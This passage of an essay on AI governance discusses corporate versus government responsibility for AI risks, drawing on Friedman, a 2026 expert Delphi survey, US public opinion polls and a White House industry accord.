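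Friedman told companies to stay within the rules of the game, but his essay doesn't settle whether they may spend shareholders' money on changing those rules. An executive who lobbied against a costly law could claim to be doing what the owners wanted. Heath rules out such lobbying where the law would correct a market failure, because the company would be trying to preserve a failure it profits from.

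*Moving Beyond Market Failure* objects that when companies seek favors from the state and the public suffers, the government has failed, not the market. This is a useful correction because officials who give in to a lobbyist also deserve blame, but the lobbyist is still responsible.

### Whom experts and the public would hold responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in 37 countries to rate how responsible seven groups were for dealing with each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). The survey ran over three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers.

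Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received them for most. Members of the public affected by AI mostly got a 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert warned that giving responsibility to people without power "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability", which is nearly the opposite of Young's view. The experts also gave fairly low ratings to companies that supply computing power and data. Investors and employees weren't among the seven groups.

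The study can't show why the experts held developers responsible, because Saeri and his colleagues asked for a single rating of responsibility, which they defined as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. An expert who thought developers cause the danger and one who thought only developers have the skills to fix it could both have answered 5. Many of the remaining disagreements are about values, so more data wouldn't settle them. People who already worry about AI may also have been more likely to take part.

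Competition between developers or states was one of the risks. The experts estimated about a 17% chance that within five years it would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They lowered this to 7% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. Saeri and his colleagues worry that developers and governments, the two groups with the most responsibility, could fail together, because developers that fear falling behind are tempted to press governments for weaker rules.

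The American public also holds both companies and governments responsible, at least when pollsters let people name more than one. In a May 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), 54% of registered voters said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for dealing with AI, 51% said the federal government should, and 39% said state governments should. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error.

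When people have to choose who should govern AI, most prefer the government. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters favored government-led safety standards over company-led ones by 62% to 24%. In the same poll, 78% favored mandatory standards and 8% favored no regulation, but the no-regulation option put all responsibility on users, which few people would accept. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead in regulating AI, 15% preferred the states, and a third weren't sure.

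People are less certain about who should check models day to day. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* found no consensus. Only 18% of Americans chose a coalition of industry leaders to monitor AI safety, compared with 29% of those who use AI every day. When Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* asked people whom they trusted more to decide whether a model was safe, 30% said the US government and 14% said Anthropic, but 56% didn't know enough about the case to say. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict rules, found that Americans most wanted international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations to decide how advanced AI develops, with technology companies in fourth place.

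Americans have little confidence in either AI companies or the government. In a September 2026 poll, 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). But about 8 in 10 said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Majorities in every age group also doubted that government policy would ensure the proper use of AI (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*). Many people therefore seem to want the government to oversee AI but doubt that it will do so well.

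Polls are relevant to who has legitimate authority over AI, though they can't show who is to blame for a harm. An executive who says that the public has chosen rapid development with few rules is mistaken. The preference for outside control extends beyond the United States. In a survey described by Social Europe, majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

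### Responsibility for one's own technology

The companies that signed the White House Accord declared with Trump that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to IANS. The companies also promised to carry out the accord's controls and audits whether or not a law required them.

This division of work is sensible for many dangers. Alder knows its models best, profits from them and can fix them, so it should test them, keep them from escaping and protect them from theft without waiting for Birch or Congress.

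But the speed of the race isn't part of any one company's "own technology". Suppose Alder and Birch both follow every step of the accord, and each gives its safety researchers as much time as it can without losing its place. Each has looked after its own technology, but together they may still be moving too fast for researchers to keep up. Slowing both down requires either an agreement that each can rely on or a rule from someone with authority over both. The signatories have no authority over one another, or over DeepSeek or Mistral.

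Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants more than the industry's own promises, and Amodei has also called for a law to control the pace. Trump objects that limits would help China. His objection is about whether a common limit would be wise, and it doesn't show that companies could set one without the government. Officials who decide against a limit are responsible for that choice and should be able to defend it.

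Developers still have duties while no limit exists. They can tell the truth about their tests and report accidents without giving up much of their lead, so competition is a poor excuse for failing to do so. Competition is a better excuse for a company that refuses to stop unless others do, provided that its models are safer than those that would replace them and that it supports a fair rule for everyone. Friedman would object to executives deciding how much profit to sacrifice for the public, but he also required companies to be honest.

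Governments also have to earn the authority to set limits. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organizations asked the Trump administration to publish its framework for overseeing frontier AI so that Congress could use it in writing a law. They argued that a government that reviews AI models must itself be open to public oversight, because otherwise voters couldn't tell whether officials were using their power for safety or for politics.
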